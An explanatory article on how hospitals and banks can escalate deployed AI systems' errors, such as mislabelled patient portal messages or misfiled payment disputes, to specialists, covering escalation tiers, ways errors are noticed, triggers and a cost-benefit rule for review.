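# Escalating AI errors that need a specialist to diagnose

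## What is an escalation structure for AI errors, and why do some errors need a specialist?

An escalation structure for AI errors is an agreed set of tiers, triggers, roles and deadlines for passing a deployed AI system's mistakes to people with more knowledge or authority. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, for sending an error to the next tier. Most organisations already have something similar for computer faults, where a user calls the help desk, the help desk calls an engineer, and a serious enough fault goes to a director. Escalation is harder for AI systems that handle medical, legal or financial material because some of their mistakes look like correct work to the people who run them, and it takes a nurse, a lawyer or a compliance officer to see what went wrong.

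Medicine and banking have the best-documented practice. In both, the AI's job is often just to read an incoming message and classify it. Santamaria-Pang, Tuan and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIC*, report that physicians receive an average of 40 messages a day through MyChart, the patient portal of the records company Epic, and that some receive up to 150. Earlier studies found that more than half of such messages were administrative, so the team built a classifier at Johns Hopkins Medicine that marks each one "Admin" or "Clinical". At Duke's endocrinology clinic, a language model labels every patient message as it arrives, and the triage nurses see the label before they open the message. In February 2026, DIHI, the Duke innovation institute behind the system, was working on automatic routing of scheduling requests, forms and insurance authorisations, which would mean that the label alone determines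 who reads a message first.

Banks started earlier. By 2023 all ten of the largest US commercial banks had chatbots in customer service, according to the CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance*. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator.)

### Roles and terms

The vendor is the company that built or supplied an AI system, and the deployer is the organization that uses it, such as a hospital or bank. The operator is the person or team that runs the system day to day and can change its settings, but has no expertise in the field where it is used. A specialist has the professional knowledge to say whether and why an output is wrong. The definitions in the EU's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, instead use "provider" for the vendor and "operator" for providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others.

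An AI error is an output or action of a deployed AI system that is wrong, unsafe or against a rule that applies to it, whether or not harm followed. Official vocabularies mostly classify events by harm. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, proposes calling an event an "AI incident" when an AI system leads to actual harm and an "AI hazard" when it could plausibly do so. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no consensus definition of an incident in July 2025. The wider term "error" works better for escalation because whoever first finds an error, such as a mislabelled message, usually doesn't yet know whether it harmed anyone, and because a near miss, an error caught in time, has the same cause as one that nobody caught.

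### Two misfiled messages

Both of the following cases are invented.

A patient messages her clinic through the portal to ask for a refill because her prescription has run out. She mentions that her ankles have been swelling and that she gets breathless when she lies down. The AI files the message as a routine refill request, in the same queue as the others.

A customer of a US bank writes in the bank's app that he does not recognise a charge on his debit card. The AI files his message as a service complaint and puts it in the same queue as complaints about waiting times and the new app.

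Suppose the operator at the clinic checks the first message. The patient asked for a refill, and the label is "refill". That category exists, the message went to its queue, and somebody there will answer it. The message passes every test the operator knows how to apply, but the operator cannot judge whether swelling and breathlessness change what kind of message this is.

Designers of medical triage systems have rules for this sort of mixture. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) prompts the model to label a message by its "most severe signal", and to choose the higher-risk label when it is uncertain between two neighbouring ones. Under that rule, the label would depend on the patient's breathlessness, and her request for tablets would hardly matter. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) uses a six-level urgency scale,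 and its sample message for the top level, which covers life-threatening symptoms, is from a patient with really bad shortness of breath. The patient in the invented case is breathless lying down but has not said how badly, and where she belongs on such a scale is a clinical question.

Clinicians don't label every message that mentions a symptom as clinical, so an operator who followed that rule would be cautious but would mislabel some messages. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues taught their model with sample messages that a physician had checked. In one of them, labeled "Admin", a patient asks to reschedule an appointment after waking up with congestion and a headache. A headache can therefore leave a message administrative while some other symptom makes it clinical, and most of what the specialist contributes is knowing how to tell these cases apart.

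This has been hard for AI systems. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three physicians independently read each of 2,000 real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The physicians found a clinical hazard in 165. GPT-5.5, the best general-purpose language model in the study, flagged 53 of those, about a third. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, and the researchers left out messages that were only about refills, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a refill label hides a symptom. When the researchers also gave GPT-5.5 labelled examples to consult, it caught every hazard in a set of 41 messages scripted by physicians, but only 43 of the 165 in the real messages. An operator who tested the system only on scripted messages would not have learned how many real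 hazards it missed.

The bank's label, "complaint", looks right for a different reason, which is that the customer is unhappy about a charge. But Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, lists an unauthorised transfer among several kinds of "error" (Benton, 2025, *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E*). This legal "error" is a problem with a payment, separate from the AI's error of filing the message as a complaint. Once a customer reports a payment error, in speech or writing, the bank must investigate promptly and normally finish within ten business days. The customer doesn't have to use legal terms. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, a bank must treat even a request for information as an error notice, unless the customer clearly only wants a duplicate for tax or other records. Yet the CFPB's chatbot report warns that chatbots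 and scripts may recognise a dispute only from particular words or phrasing. An operator who has never read Regulation E has no reason to suspect that "complaint" is the wrong label, or that a deadline may be running while the message sits in the queue.

### Why no alarm sounds

An outage is easy to notice because pages stop loading, monitoring software alerts an engineer, and customers call. In the two invented cases, the system is running, it responds at normal speed, and its output is a valid category in the right format, so an engineer's dashboard would look normal.

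Fluency makes the problem worse when the output is a piece of writing. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, described simulations in which physicians answered patient messages with the help of an AI draft that contained an error. He said 75% of the physicians missed it. They had all the knowledge they needed, but they were trying to get through a message and nobody had asked them to diagnose a fault. Because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, having a specialist somewhere in the workflow is not the same as having a specialist tier.

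The same error can also repeat. Unlike a clerk who misreads one message, a classifier that treats a refill request with symptoms as a plain refill may do so for every similar message, in every clinic that uses it, until somebody changes it. The Johns Hopkins classifier's errors were unevenly spread across topics. Santamaria-Pang and colleagues report about 89% accuracy overall, but accuracy was above 80% in only 58 of the 81 topics in the test messages. At the event that Healthcare Innovation covered, Nicoleta Economou, who runs Duke Health's AI evaluation programme, said that an AI error can recur across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it, and that the pattern is easy to miss without a clear link to the AI.

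That link is often missing. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, points out that patients mostly cannot see the AI tools a hospital uses, so they may not mention one when they report a problem. Staff may not make the connection either. For example, a nurse who finds the breathless patient's message two days late might reasonably blame the backlog.

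### Three tiers and two directions

The work of dealing with such errors falls into three tiers.

| Tier | What it does | At the clinic | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator tier | Technical fixes: settings, prompts, routing, switching a function off | IT analyst | Team that runs the app's AI |
| Specialist tier | Expert diagnosis: whether the output is wrong, and why | Nurse or physician | Compliance officer |
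| Policy tier | Decisions about rules, permitted uses and acceptable risk | AI governance body, senior leadership | Senior compliance and risk managers |

Organisations divide responsibilities differently, but the split is recognisable. Joyce and colleagues describe deployment teams with a "technology owner", who understands the tool, and a "business owner", who understands the clinical work it affects. When the tool comes from a vendor, some health systems pick the technology owner from their IT staff. A governance body sits above both owners, and the white paper calls for a way to escalate significant safety events to that body and, when warranted, to senior leadership. Duke Health has published a similar review process.

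IT departments have long distinguished two kinds of escalation. FitSM's *Part 0* (2016), the vocabulary for a free family of IT service management standards, defines escalation as a change of responsibility for a case or activity to another person or group. Functional escalation transfers responsibility to someone with different competencies or privileges, and hierarchical escalation transfers it to someone with more authority. The step from operator to specialist is functional, while the step from specialist to policy tier is mainly hierarchical. For example, a nurse can explain why "refill" was the wrong label, but she probably cannot decide that the AI may no longer file any message that mentions a symptom.

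Mixing up the two directions wastes time. An operator who takes concerns about the refill message to the head of IT reaches someone with more authority but no more ability to interpret it. Ordinary IT practice slightly encourages this mistake because the person who knows more is normally a better engineer. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary*, for instance, describes functional escalation as a transfer to a technical team with more expertise. The errors discussed here require knowledge from another profession, so FitSM's looser wording fits better.

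Escalation also requires what FitSM calls a "change of responsibility." If the operator emails a nurse to ask whether a label looks odd, and the nurse is busy, the error hasn't been escalated, because the operator is still responsible for it and cannot diagnose it.

### Handing over a case and escalating an error

In customer service, "escalation" can also mean a live hand-off, in which a chatbot passes one customer's case to a human agent. Escalating an error means asking why the system went wrong, which concerns every case the system handles.

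The hand-off itself matters. The CFPB collected complaints from people stuck in what it called "doom loops", where a chatbot kept repeating itself and they couldn't reach a person. But a hand-off does little about the errors described above, because something has to trigger it. The triage prompt in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* has the model rate its own confidence as high, medium or low, and a clinic could send every low-confidence message to a nurse. If the AI labels the breathless patient's message "refill" with high confidence, this rule won't send it to a nurse.

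Helping one patient or customer can leave the cause of the error in place. Suppose a nurse working through the refill queue notices the word "breathless" and phones the patient at once. That is the right first step, and it may be enough for this patient. But if the nurse then only corrects the label, the classifier is unchanged, and the next such patient depends on the next nurse reading as carefully. A complaint in the CFPB's report describes a similar problem at a bank. The bank's chat service told a customer it would open a dispute. A week later the customer found that nobody had, and received the same promise again. The second promise failed too, and by then the customer was dealing with a third agent. Each agent handled the case afresh, and nothing in the complaint suggests that anyone asked why the disputes were not being opened.

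### No standard to copy

A hospital that wants an escalation structure for its clinical AI has no ready-made one to adopt. Joyce and colleagues found in March 2026 "no widely adopted organizational practices and procedures" for keeping patients safe when clinical AI tools are in use. They add that clear accountability for each tool is often lacking, and that many health systems don't have the expertise to foresee the risks. They drew on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators, so this is an informed judgement rather than a survey result. Economou likewise told the March event that there is still no standard way to detect when AI contributed to a safety event.

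Banks are somewhat better placed, at least for disputed payments, because Regulation E defines what counts as an error and how long the bank has to deal with it. Once a compliance officer has seen the misfiled message, the regulation settles much of what must happen next. The clinic has no comparable regulation to consult about swollen ankles. Deployers and vendors in both fields may also have legal duties to report certain errors, but those duties help only after somebody has noticed the error.

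## How are errors noticed when the people using the AI cannot recognise them?

An escalation structure can address an error only after the error enters it, which usually happens in one of six ways. Four depend on somebody noticing a problem while doing something else. In the other two, sampled audits and automated monitoring, the organisation deliberately looks for errors.

| Way in | What happens | Who has to notice first |
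|---|---|---|
| User report | Someone who works with the AI tells IT or a manager | That member of staff |
| AI flag | Someone filing an ordinary incident report marks that AI was involved | Staff, who must also suspect the AI |
| Thumbs-down button | A user clicks to reject an output | The user reading that output |
| Complaint | A patient or customer objects | The person affected |
| Sampled audit | A specialist rereads a sample of past cases | Nobody |
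| Automated monitoring | Software tracks the AI's inputs, outputs and later corrections | Nobody |

### Staff reports and the AI flag

Hospitals already have systems for reporting patient-safety events such as falls and wrong doses, so the easiest way to cover AI is to add a question to the form, as MedStar Health has done. At the March 2026 event that Healthcare Innovation covered, Economou said Duke Health was also introducing a flag, and an inbox where staff can send the AI governance team problems that aren't safety events. A wrong label that has harmed nobody would belong there. Economou listed workflow disruption and over-reliance on the AI among the early warnings that ordinary incident reporting often misses.

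Ratwani called MedStar's version "a weak solution" that wouldn't catch much. Staff may attribute a problem to something other than the AI, and then they have no reason to tick the box. He would still keep the flag, because a hospital needs some immediate way to report problems and this is what MedStar has for now. MedStar is working towards testing its AI tools at regular intervals, much as the Leapfrog Group, a US hospital-safety organisation, already tests decision-support software.

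Pennsylvania's experience suggests that few reports of AI errors may come in. Hospitals and other facilities there filed more than 300,000 safety reports in 2024, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, an interview with the data director of the Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that collects them. The agency's analysts searched a limited sample of reports for AI involvement. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025), they say they have identified very few that describe AI as a cause or contributing factor. More often, the AI had caught something, such as a finding on a scan that a person had missed. In one exception, a new AI program sent staff so many notifications that they were reportedly late in spotting an urgent finding.

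The analysts don't conclude that AI errors are rare. A search may miss a report that doesn't mention "AI" or the product's name. Staff may not know that a device uses AI, or may not see how its design contributed to an error, and so leave out the relevant details. A clinician may also follow a bad recommendation without anyone realising it was bad until much later. This could happen with the refill message. If the breathless patient ends up in hospital three weeks after getting her tablets, the staff who admit her will be thinking about her symptoms and are unlikely to consider the label on an old portal message.

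Staff reports can work very well when the person who suspects a fault can check for it. The same newsletter describes a case that didn't involve AI. One Sunday night, a nurse realised that her pager wasn't receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular heartbeat. She sent it a test page, then tested the other pagers on her unit, and none of them worked. The fault affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed. She knew what a working pager does and could test one immediately. A nurse who sees one odd label has no test that quick, and one odd label doesn't prove much, because a classifier with 89% accuracy, like the one at Johns Hopkins, gets about one message in nine wrong even when it is working as designed.

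A 2026 survey by ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit, had 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision.

The survey is too small to give an error rate for US hospitals, and believing that an output was wrong is not the same as diagnosing the error. Still, "unsure" was the most common answer, though the respondents' job is to know about such errors. There is also reason to doubt some of the 34%. The AI tools that respondents encountered most were ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Ratwani said his organisation's evaluations of scribes found multiple errors in each patient encounter, including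 omissions. A clinician can't always tell from a generated note that something is missing, as *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (2026) points out.

Comparing the 31% with Pennsylvania's very few reports suggests that people see more AI errors than they report, though the two sources cover different places and count different things.

### What professionals miss when the error is in front of them

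A lack of reports could also mean that few errors occurred. To find out what people overlook, researchers need to know which errors were present, so in two experiments they controlled the errors.

The simulation that Ratwani described in March is probably the one that Biro and colleagues published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them before the replies were ready to "send". According to the PcMED Project's summary of the study, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians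 missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one of the 20 dealt with all four.

According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 participants (65% to 75%) failed to address the errors adequately. Ratwani's 75% is therefore the top of the range, and the average was somewhat lower. Of the physicians, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A physician who trusts a draft and has just approved it will not report it.

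The experiment was small, with twenty physicians and four faulty drafts, and live use differs from it in one respect. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, and in the real-world pilots clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. This presumably keeps some errors from reaching patients. But an edit doesn't show that the physician found the error, since a physician can rewrite the greeting and leave a wrong instruction in place. Correcting an AI draft may also take longer than writing a reply, according to an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

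The other experiment tested whether people notice an AI getting worse. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The paper calls all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 had finished their residency. Participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra clue to the malfunction.

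Participants got 81% right in the first block and 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing and recommend it to stop people from simply adopting the machine's answer. It didn't help here. In the last block, the group that used it got 52% right, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. This group's unassisted answers had not become significantly worse as the AI declined, but they changed some of their correct answers after seeing its recommendation.

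Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

It is odd that most participants didn't report that the AI had got worse, because they often disagreed with it. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants could be right only by rejecting the AI's. The average score of 58% means that they did so on nearly six recordings out of ten. Overriding a wrong output protects one patient, but for the error to be escalated, the person also has to see it as a sign of something wrong with the system and tell someone.

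Jones, the Pennsylvania data director, raised a related question in her interview with the Betsy Lehman Center about whether it should count as an event when a clinician disregards an AI recommendation because it isn't clinically appropriate. She suggested that her agency may hear little about such cases because clinicians take them for granted. Pennsylvania requires facilities to report incidents without serious harm, and these make up about 96% of its reports, so the obstacle there is probably that people don't think of an override as a near miss, not that the rules exclude near misses.

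Automation bias is a likely reason for both results. People accept a wrong answer, as in the heart-sound trial, or fail to look for something the AI didn't flag, which is the danger in the refill queue. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that participants who had heard the AI was 96% accurate may have concluded that they, not the AI, were getting worse. In the group that answered first, confidence in their own judgement had already dropped by the third block, while trust in the AI didn't drop significantly until the fourth.

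The trial has clear limits. The AI's performance declined quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real malfunction might be subtler or come and go. The participants knew almost nothing else about the patients. They also had no other patients waiting, which probably made their task easier than a clinician's.

These results raise a problem for the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization, which all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before acting on them. Toro-Tobon (2026) argues in *Clinician in the loop* that this advice rests on a fragile assumption, that clinicians can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems at the same time. For real oversight, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene, according to Duke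 Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary from Duke and Erasmus MC, a hospital in Rotterdam. Participants in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they liked and had the final say, but they lacked knowledge of the system because the accuracy figure they had been given was no longer true.

### Buttons, and who has time to click them

Clicking a thumbs-down button is much easier than filing an incident report. The button quickly catches errors that users recognise and care about enough to report, with the output attached. But it relies on the judgement of whoever is looking at the output. At the clinic, that is someone working through refill requests, and a refill request labelled "refill" looks correct to them.

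Radiologists have had buttons for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI for some time, and some doubt that they help. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the US, between April and June 2024. One said that such a button isn't monitoring, because some people click and some don't, and those who do tend to click on the errors and skip the normal cases. The clicks therefore don't give an error rate, because the number of cases checked is unknown. If thumbs-downs double in a month, the AI may have got worse, or a new colleague who clicks more often may have joined the department. Another radiologist pointed out that vendors sell AI as a way to reduce radiologists' workload, and an extra click for every scan would add to it.

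The radiologists interviewed complained most often about lack of time. Some had hours set aside for AI work, but one had done it voluntarily, "without getting paid for this work or even getting time recognised". Another said there was no definition of an "AI adverse event", which made it unclear what to report to the vendor or how. Ten of the 16 weren't monitoring any AI, mostly because their projects were still in early validation. Chow and colleagues had looked for radiologists with experience of AI or an interest in it, so the average department was probably no further along. Practice may have changed since 2024, but the incentives the radiologists described have little to do with the technology.

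Some departments had made reporting easier by letting radiologists save a doubtful case to a shared folder or scan a QR code that opened a short form. A local AI lead with time set aside for the job reviewed the cases and told colleagues what was causing the AI's mistakes. One interviewee thought people give more feedback when they hear what happened to it, and that otherwise "it just fades off".

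The problem extends beyond radiology. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians described limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors. Official guidance also leaves this gap. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support software that learns from data, and none included a recommendation to involve health professionals in surveillance once a product is on the market.

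### Complaints from patients and customers

Sometimes the person affected knows something that nobody in the organisation does. The bank customer knows that he didn't make the payment, and the app team could not find that out through their own checks. If nobody deals with his message, he will probably write again.

His second message may not help. It will be angrier and will mention the bank's failure to reply, so an AI that filed the first message as a service complaint may be even more likely to file this one the same way. Complaints can reveal AI errors only if some of them reach a person without passing through the AI that made the error.

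The patient is less likely to complain. She asked for a refill and got one, so she may well assume that somebody read the part about her ankles and her breathing and wasn't worried. If she gets worse, the clinic may learn of the error through a sentinel event, the hospital term for a death or serious harm that calls for immediate investigation. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes both user complaints and sentinel events as reactive signals that are unlikely to be sufficient on their own for generative AI in health.

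### Audits by specialists

In a sampled audit, a specialist rereads past cases whether or not anyone has objected to them. This is the most direct way to find the refill error, because the specialist reading the message knows what breathlessness lying down can mean. Hospitals already review their own doctors' work routinely, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* proposes similar ongoing monitoring of AI. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the argument of Price, a legal scholar who wants AI that depends less on clinicians' supervision but would still have experts spot-check random samples after launch.

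The errors a clinic finds depend on where it draws its sample. A clinic that audits only the messages its AI was unsure about will never see an error the AI made with high confidence, and one that audits only messages with thumbs-downs will review errors people had already noticed. The breathless patient's message turns up only if someone samples the ordinary refill queue, where nearly everything is fine. Reviewing that queue is dull, and the clinic may need a large sample. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that occasional, unplanned review by clinicians is likely to miss important kinds of failure, while having them read every message is impractical and causes errors through fatigue.

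The auditor can be biased too. Most of the radiologists who had evaluated an AI compared its results with the radiology reports afterwards and treated the reports as the truth. If the radiologist had seen the AI's result before writing the report, the two may agree and both be wrong. In the heart-sound trial, participants' answers before they saw the recommendation were more reliable than their final ones, so an auditor should probably write down a label for each message before seeing the AI's, then compare the two. Cognitive forcing failed in the trial because people could revise their answers, which an audit need not allow.

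Basu and colleagues' physicians reviewed the Medicaid messages in roughly this way. Three of them read every message, for a total of 6,000 readings.

### Automated monitoring

Software can monitor every case without lapses in attention. The simplest kind tracks the AI's inputs and outputs and alerts the operator when the pattern changes, for example when the share of messages labelled "refill" jumps after an update. Nobody has to know the right answer for any particular message. Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions this way.

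The trial's data support counting disagreements as a way to notice errors. In the first block, when the AI was wrong on one recording in ten, the published scores imply that participants disagreed with it at most 29% of the time. By the last block, they disagreed 58% of the time. Software that only counted disagreements would have recorded the rate at least doubling, though only six of the 48 participants mentioned the decline unprompted. The clinic could count the labels that nurses correct, and the bank could count the complaints that staff later reopen as disputes. For this to work, the software has to log each correction so that a record remains after someone overwrites the label.

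A more ambitious version compares the AI's output with what a professional later wrote. One radiologist in the US was using language-processing software to extract diagnoses from radiology reports and list those that differed from the AI's, so that a person could review them. Others doubted that the technique was ready, since the software might misread a report and produce a false disagreement. Language models have improved a great deal since those interviews, so that objection is probably weaker now. But the comparison can still miss an error if the AI influenced the professional's report.

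Automated monitoring is worst at catching errors that have been there from the start. If the clinic's AI has always filed refill requests that mention symptoms as plain refills, the share of refills is the same every week and nothing looks unusual. The invented refill error may well be of this kind. To find such an error with software, someone has to think of an outcome that would reveal it. The clinic could list patients who needed urgent care within a week of a "refill" message, and the bank could list "complaints" that ended with the refund of a disputed charge. An operator can run such a search in an afternoon but is unlikely to know which outcomes to search for, so a specialist has to help design the monitoring before anyone has noticed an error.

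There is little evidence on how well any of this works in practice. A 2024 review, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 sources, a third of them opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third simulations. It found one guideline, which contained little about specific metrics or statistical methods. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a hospital AI agent whose developers combined live feedback from clinicians, technical monitoring and controlled experiments in one continuous system. They knew of no earlier published example of this combination, and they argue that a hospital can't rely only on later audits and user complaints to monitor quality.

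## What should send an error up to the next tier?

The person who first notices a possible error often can't easily judge how much it matters. If the clinic leaves that judgment to its operator, the operator probably won't escalate the refill message. With triggers, a specialist does most of the judging in advance by setting conditions for escalation, and the operator only has to check whether one is met.

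### Kinds of trigger

The most obvious reason to send an error up is severity, meaning that it did serious harm or could have done. Severity is also the hardest trigger for an operator to apply, since rating the refill message requires knowing what swollen ankles and breathlessness can lead to. A severity scale for operators has to refer to things they can see, such as a visit to the emergency department, a wrong dose or a loss above a fixed sum. It may also need to allow for who the patient or customer is. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no escalation framework that raises an incident's severity because the victims are children or otherwise vulnerable, although the law and AI developers' own safeguards already treat such people differently.

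Irreversible harm should have a separate trigger because even moderate harm can be permanent. A bank can refund a wrong charge months later, but a clinic can't give a patient back the weeks in which treatment would have worked best. Whoever rates the error usually doesn't yet know how it will turn out, so Gomez and colleagues would first rate it by the worst outcome that the evidence allows, and lower the rating if later evidence is reassuring. They draw on environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that uncertainty about permanent damage is itself a reason for caution, because better information may arrive while there is still a choice.

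Messages on some subjects can go up every time, however mild the case looks. The World Health Organization requires countries to report every case of a few diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, without first assessing its severity. A clinic's list might include chest pain, trouble breathing, pregnancy and thoughts of suicide, and a bank's list might include any payment the customer doesn't recognise. An operator can apply such a list without understanding it, and software can search for the words, so this is the trigger most likely to catch the refill message. But someone who mentions that she now sleeps propped up on three pillows may be describing the same breathlessness without using any of the listed words. Plenty of harmless messages will also go up, like the one in the Johns Hopkins examples from a patient who had a headache and wanted to reschedule an appointment.

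A recurrence trigger fires when the same kind of error turns up, say, three times in a month, so the clinic only has to count errors. A rate trigger fires when errors exceed a set share of the cases checked, so the clinic also has to know how many cases were checked. Thumbs-down clicks can count toward a recurrence trigger, but the clinic can't calculate an error rate from them alone because they don't show how many cases were checked.

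The most drastic response to a trigger is to pause the AI. Haimovich and Fazel (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, suggest three conditions for this: a serious error that staff can attribute to the system, an error rate above a limit, or an unvalidated product update. The hospital would have a fallback workflow ready. The update condition is useful because it doesn't require anyone to notice an error first. They add that none of the evidence they reviewed tests whether such measures reduce harm.

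Merging all this into one score with one limit can hide a dangerous fault behind a good average. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that this can happen with any weighted average. Suppose a classifier handles ten equally common types of message. It gets nine of them right every time but misses every message that hides a symptom, so it scores 90%. A classifier that is right 85% of the time on all ten types scores lower, even though it catches most of the hidden symptoms. Lonkar recommends setting a separate limit for each critical kind of error, so that a high overall score can't make up for exceeding one.

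### When is a review worth its cost?

Every escalation uses some of a specialist's time, so the clinic has to decide how much suspicion is enough. One way is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it should prevent. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, L the loss if nobody corrects it, r the chance that the reviewer catches the error, and c the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the clinic pays c, and the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − r), because the reviewer will miss some errors. The review is worth its cost when the reduction is bigger than c:

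p × L × r > c

Lonkar derives essentially the same condition for checking figures that software has read from financial documents.

Suppose a message has a 2% chance of being in the wrong queue (p = 0.02), the resulting loss would be $5,000, and a review costs $40. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors (r = 0.6), the review prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.6 = $60, so the clinic should escalate. If the reviewer catches only 25%, the review prevents an expected loss of $25, which is less than it costs. The review breaks even when r is 0.4.

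In the standard version of this rule, as *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes it, an answer should go to review when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. This version leaves out r, so in effect it assumes that the reviewer never misses a fault. Here the threshold is $40 / $5,000, or 0.8%, so a 2% chance of error would justify the review whoever did it.

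In Biro and colleagues' simulation, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts, which would make r about 0.33 and a review worth $33, less than it costs. A nurse who receives one message with the question "Should this have been a refill?" ought to do better, because she is looking for a fault. The head of IT would do much worse, with r so close to zero that hardly any loss would be large enough to justify asking him. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) similarly concludes that AI agents should pass work to a more senior agent more readily when that agent is reliable, errors do a lot of damage and asking takes few resources.

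How much the reviewer checks also matters. In an experiment for *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer that looked up a single item caught about a third of the errors planted in AI drafts, while nine lookups caught them all. The experiment counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours. On those figures, a full check is worth doing only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error, while a single lookup is worth doing above about 1.6%. A quick look at many messages can therefore be worthwhile even where a full review of each would not be.

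A poor review can also keep an error from reaching a later review that might have caught it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. In one design, a case that the AI flags goes to a reviewer and then skips the ordinary review. When the simulated reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors they received instead of 80%, 24 jurisdictions reached the study's target. When the AI's detection rate dropped by the same amount instead, 25 did, because ordinary review could still catch errors the AI had missed. A difference of one jurisdiction in a simulation is slight, but something similar could happen at the clinic, where nobody is likely to look at the refill message again if a nurse wrongly clears it.

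The $40 includes both the nurse's pay and the cost of making other patients wait while she reads. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts this waiting as part of the cost of review, so a check requires stronger grounds for suspicion when the reviewer is busy. Past a certain workload, r falls as well. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of outputs times the review time for each can't exceed the time that reviewers have. If the clinic sends its nurse 200 messages a week that need ten minutes each, and she has 20 hours, she can review 120 of them properly and must rush or skip the rest. The paper cites patent offices, where examiners who get fewer hours per application after a promotion search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid.

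The AI's own confidence is a poor source for p. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on tasks such as loan approval and content moderation, using records of what people had decided. It compared each model's implicit estimate of its own accuracy with its real accuracy, and the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and a real accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low on one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high on one set of moderation decisions.

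Stronger models have come out since, and training may help with part of the problem. The researchers trained one model to weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of asking. It then made the right choice almost every time when the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score dropped to about 84%. So an AI may be able to apply the rule, but p should come from the clinic's own audits of similar messages.

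People will probably set L too low, because AI errors repeat. If the fault behind one misfiled message will misfile ten, the loss is $50,000, and even the reviewer who catches a quarter of errors prevents an expected loss of $250. Some losses have no sensible price, and Lonkar would use dollar estimates only where evidence supports them and severity classes elsewhere. Legal duties also override the calculation. A bank has to investigate a disputed $15 debit even if the investigation costs more than $15.

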